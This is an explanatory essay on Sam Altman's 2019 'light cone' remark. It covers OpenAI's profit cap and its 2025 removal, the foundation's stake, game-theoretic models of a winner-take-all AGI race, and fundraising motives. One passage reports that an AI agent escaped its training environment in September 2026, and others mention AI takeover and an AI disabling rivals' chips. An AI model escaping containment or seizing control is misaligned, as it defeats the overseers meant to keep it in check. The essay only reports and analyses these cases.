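Altman announced the end of the cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published on 5 May. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not suit "a world of many great AGI companies". Everyone would have ordinary stock instead.

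This explanation is directly relevant to the 2019 remark, whether or not its forecast is right. Someone who now expects several successful AGI companies has less reason to fear that one group of investors will own everything.

Altman had other reasons too. In the letter he wrote that supplying AI to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He told reporters that people wanted to use AI far more than OpenAI had expected, and that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). He added that OpenAI did not want to be a fully normal company.

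Investors had also made tens of billions of dollars in recent funding conditional on a restructuring, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. A round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025, and an earlier round had given it two years. Altman did not mention these conditions when he explained why the cap no longer made sense.

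OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation can still appoint and replace the company's directors.

The foundation's warrant will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation will receive. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but doesn't give the formula. The Information, citing one unnamed person involved in the talks, reported that the extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a company valuation of $5 trillion.

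### What the foundation owns now

The foundation's latest tax filing values its holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), this consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, not counting the value of its claim to profits above the caps.

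The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. In May 2026, with OpenAI valued at $852 billion, Luciano-Adams reported testimony that the foundation's stake was approaching $200 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so the testimony implies a stake closer to 23%. Dilution from the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would explain the difference.

That November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described another round, which could bring in up to $9 billion more. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of 22% or 23% would be worth $275 billion to $290 billion, not counting the warrant. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and any new shares it sells then will reduce the percentage again.

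The foundation is therefore very rich by ordinary standards, but it has given away little of its wealth so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), said the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against the risks of AI.

### The critics' case

*Not for Private Gain*, a letter written before Altman gave his explanation, warned that removing the cap could mean "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. But its main concern was control. It argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing its power over the company, and compared the plan to a charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. When OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, it addressed much of this concern but not the one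 about the cap.

The financial objection depends on charity law. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains that a charity's assets must serve its purpose, so anyone who takes them for private gain has to pay full market value. The right to all profits above the caps was such an asset. The nonprofit gave up one financial claim and received another, although Altman called the change "not a sale".

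The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the nonprofit had given up far too much, noting that Brockman had once promised to return "all but a fraction" of the value to the world. Its statement, quoted by Mowshowitz and Lovely, estimates the loss at "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". Taylor had called the foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Midas Project replied that, from the public's perspective, it might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history. Both could be accurate, because Taylor was comparing the foundation with other charities, while the Midas Project was comparing it with what it had been entitled to.

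Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. These figures are higher than the rough $100 billion above because he gave weight to futures in which OpenAI becomes worth far more than its valuation. That is the right way to value a claim on everything above a threshold. An investor would pay for such a claim even when the company was worth less than the threshold, since it might grow. But he did not give a full calculation, and neither estimate explicitly accounts for the 20% annual increases.

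Mowshowitz also had a good answer to the argument about fundraising. OpenAI might need to offer new investors uncapped shares, but this gave it no reason to lift the caps on money that earlier investors had already put in. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed *Not for Private Gain*, went further and argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really constrain fundraising. That is less convincing, since OpenAI had long been offering later investors much lower multiples. Mowshowitz allowed that OpenAI might have needed to give way for other reasons, such as Microsoft's power to block the restructuring.

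Mowshowitz also rejected a comparison with the clothing company Patagonia. Altman had named it in his letter as another public benefit corporation, and an OpenAI employee repeated the point in October. Mowshowitz replied that a nonprofit owns 98% of Patagonia's shares.

Lovely used the light cone remark most directly against removing the cap on investor profits. Writing in Obsolete, he cited it alongside the $30.9 trillion estimate of OpenAI's value and noted that Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under the old terms. With 27% of the shares and no further dilution, it would have more than $8 trillion. He also asked why anyone would use political capital to remove caps that affect only enormous profits, unless investors now saw a real chance of reaching them.

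### A broken promise or a changed forecast

The 2019 remark combined a forecast with a moral judgement, and Altman could abandon the forecast and drop the cap without changing the judgement. Brockman and Sutskever had allowed for this in their announcement, where they wrote that they might "update our implementation as the world changes". They promised to remain committed to the mission however the world evolved, but they did not promise to keep the cap.

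There is some evidence that Altman kept the judgement. When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, he published a long post arguing against letting a few companies or governments control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But believing that many people should use and control AI is compatible with letting shareholders of the company that sells it earn very large profits.

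The new structure is also consistent with the literal wording of the remark, since no one group of investors owns everything. But Altman objected to private backers taking a fortune that he thought should belong to everyone, and private owners now hold roughly three quarters of the shares.

His changed forecast is a weaker defence than it appears, because the value of the cap depends on how much OpenAI earns and only indirectly on how many rivals it has. Suppose five AGI companies share $500 trillion equally. None of them dominates, but OpenAI still gets the $100 trillion of the earlier example, so its nonprofit would be $73 trillion better off with the cap. Rivals make the cap irrelevant only if they hold down OpenAI's profits, either by taking most of the market or by forcing prices down for everyone.

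The investors' insistence on ordinary stock also suggests that they expected *V* to exceed about 1.35*K*, which supports Lovely's argument. Their capped claims had to be paid before the nonprofit received anything above the caps, so if *V* were going to end up below that level, they would have done better to keep those claims than to exchange them for 74% of the shares.

But with *K* at $275 billion, OpenAI's valuation had already passed that point. Microsoft's new stake was worth $135 billion at the restructuring, compared with a target of $92 billion under its old terms, or about $110 billion after one annual increase. Microsoft therefore had reason to want the cap removed even if it didn't expect AGI to capture anything like the value of the light cone. Ordinary shares are also easier to sell, give to employees and list on a stock exchange, and OpenAI had said in a court filing that its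 capped interests were less familiar to investors than its competitors' stock. The investors' demands are therefore good evidence that they hoped for returns in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but very weak evidence that they hoped for anything larger.

The timing also suggests that the forecast was not the whole explanation. The technology news site GeekWire reported that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 already mentioned the 20% annual increases in a footnote. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years. OpenAI had therefore agreed to loosen the limit four months before Altman cited it to the Senate as a safeguard. More than two years after the memo, he said that a world of many AGI companies had made the limit unnecessary. What he told the senators was true, but they might have been less reassured if they had known how fast the cap was due to rise. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief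 executive, defended the terms at the trial by saying that the return could just as easily have been zero. That risk is a fair reason for a high multiple, but it does not explain why the multiple should keep growing.

A changed forecast could justify a higher cap, or a lower price for removing it, but it is a poor reason to have no limit. OpenAI could have given everyone ordinary shares and still promised the foundation all the value above, say, $20 trillion. That promise would have cost investors almost nothing if Altman was right that competition would prevent any one company from earning that much, and if he was wrong, it would have prevented the outcome he had called "for sure not okay".

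The warrant does a little of what the old cap did, because it gives the foundation more as the share price rises. But it gives the foundation only extra shares, whereas the cap gave it everything above a limit, and the number of extra shares depends on the share price after fifteen years. If OpenAI's largest gains came in the twentieth year, the warrant would already have expired, and the foundation would share in them only through the stock it held by then.

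## The remark as belief that the first company to AGI takes everything

A limit on investors' returns determines who gets the money if a company wins, but not which company wins. Some critics of the AI industry think its leaders care most about winning, and the light cone remark can sound like an admission of that. On this reading, Altman thought of AGI as a winner-take-all contest, in which the first company to build it gets nearly all future value and the second gets almost nothing, however good its machine is. A company could then lose everything by spending a year on safety tests, so its leaders would fear a rival's head start more than an accident.

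The remark supports part of this reading, because Altman must have thought it possible for one company to take everything. But he was objecting to one possible outcome of that. Someone who believes that coming first would bring enormous power could just as well conclude that companies should slow down, merge or hand the work to a government. The remark is evidence of a race only if one also assumes that Altman wanted OpenAI to come first and would accept more danger to get it there.

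### Who holds this view of OpenAI

Writers who accuse AI companies of racing usually rely on evidence other than the light cone remark. Hedley and colleagues, Lovely, and Mowshowitz all quoted it in arguments about OpenAI's restructuring, and their main concern was what the nonprofit stood to lose.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, starts from OpenAI's stated mission and its definition of AGI. He argues that a machine that meets this definition can replace workers, and that employers will pay far more for a replacement than for a tool. Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions. He thinks the companies and countries racing to build AGI also want power, and that each is convinced it would use that power best. His account is close to the winner-take-all reading, although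 the prize he describes is only "a significant fraction" of the world's output. He also thinks the competitors are mistaken about what they would win, because a superintelligence would take power from its makers.

In a Fortune article about Altman's view that AGI would justify any cost, Hetzner (2024) wrote of Altman's "relentless pursuit to be the first" to develop it. But willingness to spend is weak evidence of a wish to be first. A government might spend without limit on a vaccine and still be glad if another country found one sooner.

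In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum count Altman among the industry leaders who advocate racing, citing his argument that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones do. That argument concerns a race between the United States and China, whereas in 2019 he was talking about one company and its investors. The two are easy to confuse because a company that wants its country to win has a reason to develop AGI quickly.

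Nobody has shown that the remark influenced anyone, for example by leading a rival executive to speed up or an engineer to join OpenAI. It also probably didn't start a race, because OpenAI's founders had worried since 2015 that Google would get to AGI first. For this argument, the remark is at most a possible sign of what Altman already believed.

### Why winner-take-all rewards haste

A simple example shows why the belief would matter. Suppose two companies are trying to build AGI. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If one cuts corners on safety, its chance of winning rises to 70% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 15%. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a share *w* of the prize and the loser gets the rest.

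When both companies are careful, each can expect

0.95 × [0.5*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)] = 0.475

of the prize, whatever *w* is. A company that cuts corners while its rival is careful can expect

0.85 × [0.7*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*)].

If the winner takes everything, the expected value of cutting corners is 0.595, and the company does better to cut them. If the winner takes 60%, that value falls to 0.459, and the company does better to be careful. The better choice changes when the winner's share, *w*, is about 65%.

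The rival faces the same choice. Suppose that if both cut corners, they are again equally likely to win and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. The table shows what the first company can expect in each case.

| First company | Rival | Winner takes 100% | Winner takes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Cuts corners | Careful | 0.595 | 0.459 |
| Careful | Cuts corners | 0.255 | 0.391 |
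| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When the winner takes everything, each company does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and expect 0.375 each, although each would expect 0.475 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When the winner takes only 60%, each company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so the dilemma disappears.

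The calculation depends on what the companies believe about *w*. If both wrongly think the winner will take everything, they will cut corners just as they would if it were true. So Altman's beliefs in 2019 could matter even if no company could capture the light cone.

The size of the prize doesn't affect the choices here, because doubling it doubles every figure in the table. The gap between first place and second creates the race, so two companies could race just as recklessly for a monopoly on a much less valuable product, if that product could also cause a catastrophe.

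Someone who wanted humanity to have a great future, and did not mind which company brought it about, would choose a careful approach with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a hasty one with an 85% chance. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*. He thought that delay would mean losing an immense number of lives, but argued that cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Believing that the future is vast is therefore a reason for caution, and a person who favours haste must also care a great deal about who ends up in charge of it.

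### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much to skimp on safety. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how strongly each team prefers winning to having a rival win. Enmity has the same effect as a high *w* in the example above, because it widens the gap between winning and losing. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a little less caution might put it ahead.

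David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of the race, when two players could each release an AGI and must decide whether to go first. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, *I* the cost of releasing it and *π* the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each player *D*. The player who goes second gets a share *S* of the value. The two can then expect:

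Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe does the same damage, *D*, to both players, so *D* cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose that releasing the AGI costs $100 billion, that it has a 90% chance of being safe, that a catastrophe would cost each company $5 trillion and that the follower gets none of the AGI's value. A company does better by leading than following if the AGI is worth more than $111 billion, but it can expect a profit from leading only if the AGI is worth more than $667 billion. If the AGI is worth $500 billion, a company expects to lose $150 billion by releasing it and $500 billion by letting its rival go first, so it releases the AGI despite the expected loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".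 Doubling the cost of a catastrophe widens this region, because the leader then needs an AGI worth $1.2 trillion to expect a profit but will still release one worth more than $111 billion.

Surprisingly, a worse disaster does nothing to slow the race in Tan's model. In the simpler example, cutting corners would not be worthwhile, even when the winner took everything, if each company stood to lose more than 1.2 times the whole prize in a catastrophe. The results differ because a company that holds back makes everyone safer in the example but not in Tan's model, where the other player immediately releases an equally dangerous AGI.

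Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players first choose whether to race, and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Which model fits AI companies better therefore depends on whether a company's rivals would slow down if it did.

Neither Tan's model nor *Racing to the Precipice* is evidence that the first company to AGI would take everything. Tan assumes that the follower's share, *S*, is close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner overwhelming economic and military dominance. If he is wrong, the race is less dangerous under his formula. The value at which going first is worthwhile rises with *S*, and when the two players split the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first. With the figures above, an *S* of about 45% would be enough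 to make both players wait until releasing the AGI was good for them jointly.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They focus mainly on countries. For the sake of argument, they first grant that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. They illustrate their opponents' view with a table much like the one above. If both countries hold back, they get 3 points each, and if both race, they get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, each country should race whatever the other does.

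Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that the table makes racing look too attractive. They list several catastrophes that a race would make more likely, including a takeover by AI systems that humans cannot control and preventive war. A country has a reason to attack first if it believes that its enemy is about to gain the power to dominate it. The leading country is as exposed to these dangers as any other, and perhaps more exposed to war. In the two-company example, they are arguing that a catastrophe should count as a large loss instead of zero. Caution becomes the better choice if that loss is more than 1.2 times the value of the prize.

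They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Without it, the losers could catch up, or at least resist the winner together, so coming second would be much less frightening. In effect, they argue that *w* is lower than the racers think.

Finally, they argue that a country can influence whether its rivals race, by cooperating with them or deterring them. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. Tan's model assumes almost exactly this kind of opponent. They therefore disagree with Tan mostly about how rivals behave, which can't be settled with a formula.

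This last argument is weaker for companies than for countries. Governments can sign treaties, inspect each other's facilities and threaten retaliation. A company that wants its rivals to slow down can do little more than set an example, propose common rules or ask a government to impose them. The arguments about catastrophe and domination apply equally to companies and countries.

### Why a profit cap need not slow the race

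Under OpenAI's profit cap, most of a very large prize would have gone to its nonprofit. This didn't answer the worry about racing, because a competitor that came second would still have received none of the excess.

If the winner in the two-company example takes the whole prize but must give 90% of it to the public, a careful company expects to keep 0.0475 of the prize and one that cuts corners expects to keep 0.0595. Both figures are a tenth of what they were without this rule, so cutting corners still raises a company's expected share by the same proportion.

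The same difference appears in Tan's model. With the figures above, a leader who had to give 45% of the AGI's value to the public would release it once it was worth $202 billion instead of $111 billion. If the 45% went to the follower, the leader would wait until the AGI was worth $1.1 trillion. Tan recommends a "windfall clause", an agreement to share out extraordinary profits from AI, but for his purpose it has to pay the follower.

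The cap could have encouraged caution in one way, because investors had no financial interest in anything above it. Suppose the prize is $100 trillion, investors' capped claims on OpenAI total $1 trillion, and the loser of the race still gets 10% of the prize. OpenAI could then pay its investors in full whether it won or lost, so they would want only to avoid a catastrophe. They would prefer a careful company that gives them a 95% chance of being paid to a reckless one that gives them 85%. Without a cap, the same investors would prefer the reckless company, because it would raise their expected share of the prize from 47.5% to 56.1%. OpenAI gave up this possible benefit too when it removed the cap in 2025. But the benefit depended on second place paying well. In a true winner-take-all contest, the loser's investors get nothing, so capped investors would be as impatient as anyone else.

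The winner would also gain more than money. Whoever owned the first AGI might decide what it was used for and who else could have one. A rival that feared this power would not feel much safer knowing that the winner's shareholders had agreed to modest returns. The nonprofit's directors might even have felt a duty to win if they trusted OpenAI, but not its competitors, to share the benefits.

### The promise to stop and help

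A better reply to the accusation of racing is that OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with a suitable project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. A company determined to come first would be unlikely to promise that. If the company that was behind always joined the leader, the race would end and the leader could take its time.

Tan finds that letting rivals inspect each other's progress calms the early part of a race but can set off a sprint at the end, when the player behind learns that the other has almost finished. The Charter's two-year trigger falls at about this point, so the promise would oblige OpenAI to help its rival when it would otherwise be most tempted to sprint.

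But OpenAI decides which projects deserve its help, and companies tend to think badly of their rivals' safety. Tan calls the effect of this belief the "saviour premium" and cites Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as leaders who have justified moving fast this way. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe would cost it $5 trillion, going first is worth an extra $500 billion to it, five times the cost of release in the earlier example. It would go first even if its AGI earned nothing. The more such a company fears catastrophe, the more it hurries. It could also easily decide that its rival was not safety-conscious enough to deserve help. In 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, they would probably not have counted DeepMind as value-aligned.

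The Charter also binds only OpenAI. In the winner-take-all column of the table, a company that is careful while its rival cuts corners has the worst result, 0.255. The Charter gives OpenAI no guaranteed share of the prize, or say over the AGI, in return for its help. It therefore commits OpenAI to a real sacrifice, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever had to make it.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company that believed second place was worthless would find such a pause very hard to justify, so the pause counts against the strongest form of the winner-take-all reading. However, OpenAI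 paused after an accident of its own, whereas the Charter describes stepping aside for another developer.

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. This is the same reasoning as in the two-company example, and limits that everyone obeyed would solve the problem. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

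### What Altman has said since about a single winner

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman put the winner-take-all view to Altman, saying that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, and asked whether Altman trusted himself with that power. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman replied that neither he nor any other person should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He added that "no company should be making these decisions" and that governments needed to set rules. People sometimes attribute Fridman's premise to Altman, who neither accepted nor disputed it.

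The rest of the interview offers mixed evidence for this reading. Altman expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle", which suggests he thought the stakes were high. But he also called AGI a "mile marker", closer to a beginning than an ending. When Fridman asked whether it would bring a transition on the scale of the singularity, when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow, Altman answered, "No, definitely not." If much progress remains to be made after AGI, the first company to reach it may have only a short lead, and the second still has plenty to compete for.

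Altman has repeatedly said that he would prefer more than one winner. When Loizos interviewed him again after the release of ChatGPT, he said he thought several AGIs would be better for the world than one (excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). In OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". These statements express a preference that he had obvious reasons to state in public, and they don't establish what he expects to happen.

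His most revealing comments come from a staff meeting in October 2026. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises them:

- An international body would enforce safety standards on all the leading laboratories, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
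- The main laboratories would merge, or pool their research in a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Hassabis.
- One company would build an AI that could improve itself, gain overwhelming economic power and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

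Altman favoured the international body and said of the single dominant company, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He told staff he had included it only for completeness, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of the same report. Some employees took the description as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. If they were right, Altman still saw the danger of a single winner in somebody else, as OpenAI's founders had in 2015 and 2017.

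Of Altman's later remarks, the "Eliezer plan" is the closest to capturing the light cone. Both require the company to use its lead to stop others from catching up, not just to finish first. His phrase "and we tried" had similarly implied in 2019 that capture would require an attempt. Altman evidently still thought this possible enough to discuss with his staff, and he now condemned it without his earlier qualification about investors.

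At the same meeting, he reportedly told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the meeting, treats this as the central contradiction, since every company wants a speed limit but none wants to slow down first. The two positions are compatible, though, because in the winner-take-all column of the table, each company would rather have both be careful than both cut corners, but still does better by cutting corners itself. Altman could sincerely dread a world dominated by one company and keep racing for fear that a competitor would dominate it.

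The evidence from the meeting is limited because it comes from two unnamed people and only a few of Altman's words are public. He may have meant something ordinary, since losing customers and staff to Anthropic would hurt OpenAI whether or not the first company to reach AGI takes everything. Long reports that Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which of the proposals to promote. Both the international body and the merger would require large-scale coordination among companies or governments. Until that happens, OpenAI has commercial reasons to hurry, and it would have them even if reaching AGI second were worth a great deal.

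## The remark as fundraising talk

The 2019 remark can also be read as fundraising talk. When Altman made it, OpenAI had only just begun to take investors' money, expected to need billions more, and had nothing to sell. A founder in that position has good reason to talk about how much the finished product might earn, whether or not he believes it.

### The "soft promise"

The best evidence for this is Altman's answer at the same event when Loizos asked whether OpenAI planned to earn revenue by licensing its technology or adapting algorithms for paying clients. In the reply, which Merchant quotes, Altman said, "The honest answer is that we have no idea." OpenAI's soft promise to investors was that once it had built a generally intelligent system, the company would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When people laughed, Altman admitted that this sounded like an episode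 of *Silicon Valley*, a television comedy about startups. "But it is what I actually believe is gonna happen," he said.

In the soft promise, Altman explained where a return would come from, and in the light cone remark he suggested how large it might be. Most startups that ask for money can describe a customer and a price, even if both are guesses. Altman could offer only AGI, so an investor who doubted that OpenAI would build it had almost no reason to invest.

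OpenAI had a more conventional plan within two months. When it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The two companies were probably already talking in May, so Altman may have exaggerated how little he had planned. He also expected to need more than the $1 billion. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) is named after a prediction he made at a conference that October. For comparison, the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion a year.

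### Merchant's argument about timing

Merchant argues that AGI took the place of a business model at OpenAI. He thinks investors tolerated this because years of very low interest rates had made them used to companies such as Uber and WeWork, which lost money while promising enormous scale. He bases his case on the soft promise and OpenAI's announcements, not on the light cone remark.

He then traces how OpenAI described its goal. It wrote of "human-level AI" in 2015 and "safe AI" in 2016. AGI became central in the Charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI had announced Musk's departure and said that it was looking for more funders. The term was prominent again in March 2019, when OpenAI opened to investors, and it appeared in the headline about Microsoft's billion-dollar investment that July. In July 2024, when Merchant thinks corporate customers were growing impatient, OpenAI drew up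 a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI, which it planned to share with investors. He concludes that OpenAI used the term most often at "crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history", or when it wanted to remind the press how much was at stake.

Merchant's interpretation rests on announcements he selected, and he did not count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI when it was not raising money. OpenAI sought money for much of this period, so many of its announcements would have come near a funding round whatever they were about. The part about the press also makes the pattern hard to refute, since a company nearly always has some reason to want attention. One of his examples also fits the pattern badly. When OpenAI and Microsoft announced a further $10 billion in January 2023, by far the largest investment OpenAI had received, they did not mention AGI explicitly. Merchant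 points instead to a paper two months later in which Microsoft's researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

OpenAI's leaders had decided by 2017 that AGI would cost billions, and people who believe that will naturally talk about AGI when they ask for billions. So even if their remarks coincided exactly with fundraising, there would be an innocent explanation. They were already using the term "AGI" in private emails that year, so they did not invent it for the Charter, though many of those emails were about how to raise money.

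A November 2015 email from Musk is more direct evidence that the founders thought about the effect of their words. He suggested writing OpenAI's launch post for the general public, with a link to a longer version for recruits, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He was discussing emphasis, though, and nothing in the email suggests he doubted the message.

Merchant also gives the older example of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and later said he did so because "we had to do something when we were trying to get money". McCarthy spent the rest of his career working on AI. He chose the name to attract funds for something he believed in, and Altman could have been doing the same when he talked about AGI.

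### How a small chance can justify an investment

Investors judge a risky company partly by its expected value, which is the payoff from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that has a 0.1% chance of building AGI. If it succeeds, the investor's stake will be worth $100 billion, and if it fails, the stake will be worth nothing. The expected value is

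0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

or ten times the investment, even though the investor will lose everything 999 times out of 1,000.

Under OpenAI's first-round cap, this investor could receive at most $1 billion, so the expected value falls to $1 million, an expected loss of $9 million. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Expected value without a cap | Expected value with a cap of 100 times |
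|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | $100 million |

To break even, the investor needs a one in 10,000 chance of success without the cap and a one in 100 chance with it. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year and expected to wait fifteen years would need a chance of about 4.2% with the cap.

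Because first-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, the size of the light cone did not directly increase what they could earn. It could still make the investment more attractive by making the cap seem easier to reach, since a company that might capture a large part of all future wealth would need only a tiny part of it to pay those investors the maximum.

A real investor would also consider smaller successes. A 5% chance that the company never builds AGI but sells enough useful software to return 20 times the investment is worth $10 million, the full amount invested, and the cap doesn't affect that return. Someone could therefore have invested in OpenAI in 2019 without believing what Altman said about AGI.

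Arguments from a tiny chance of a vast payoff are easy to abuse. Nobody can check whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 0.1% or a thousandth of that, and the person raising money can always describe a bigger payoff. An investor also cannot rely on averages, because a fund that made 100 independent investments, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have about a 90% chance that none succeeded.

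People have nonetheless valued OpenAI in roughly this way. *The Mask Comes Off at What Price*, an essay on the company's restructuring, argues that most of its value lies in its most extreme possible successes, and describes the pursuit of AGI as OpenAI's business model. Altman applied similar reasoning to costs in 2024, when he told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills, because "we're making AGI" (reported by Hetzner).

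### Whether Altman meant it

The obvious reply to Merchant is that Altman told a laughing audience he was serious and has never taken it back. When Loizos interviewed him again in January 2023, she recalled that people had thought him "sort of hyperbolic" in 2019 when he was "dead serious" (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). In late 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, raised the soft promise with him on its podcast. Altman said people tended to take such statements neither seriously nor literally, and that "maybe the answer is you should take us both" (a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*).

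Assurances like these are weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere fundraiser would give them too. Altman's admission that he had no idea how to make money is better evidence, since someone inventing a pitch would probably have invented a business plan to go with it. Merchant himself sees no reason to doubt that Altman was answering earnestly. Merchant considers it "immaterial" whether the people at OpenAI believed in the risks they described, because talking about those risks helped with marketing either way.

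That is right about what attracts money, and a founder who believes his own pitch may well raise more. But Altman's sincerity also determines whether investors heard an honest forecast or a deception, and whether the light cone remark is any evidence of what he expected.

A better defence of Altman is that the light cone remark argued against unlimited returns, which is a strange way to appeal to investors' greed. The example above strengthens this defence, because a cap makes the investment worthless to people who think AGI very unlikely but are tempted by the size of the prize. A founder who wanted only their money would not have imposed one.

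Still, saying that a product may become too valuable for its investors to own is a way of praising it. OpenAI had already set the cap, so the remark committed Altman to nothing new, and it made the limit sound like a sign of how much the company might be worth. Merchant notes that talk of AGI also helped OpenAI recruit researchers and win good press, and a researcher who was uneasy about working for profit might have found the remark reassuring. The defence makes it unlikely that Altman was simply trying to excite investors, but the remark could have helped OpenAI anyway.

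The founders' private emails offer some further support, since they show that the founders were not making up AGI's importance when they spoke in public. But the emails were mostly about control rather than wealth. Musk, who received many of them, was OpenAI's most important donor, so some of the emails were appeals for money.

### How OpenAI came to earn money

OpenAI's first important product was an API for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled that GPT-3 seemed "kind of cool", but "we couldn't figure out what to do with it". Later models were going to cost too much for what he called a pure science experiment, so OpenAI needed a business that could pay for them. It offered the API, which let other companies pay to send requests to GPT-3 from their own software.

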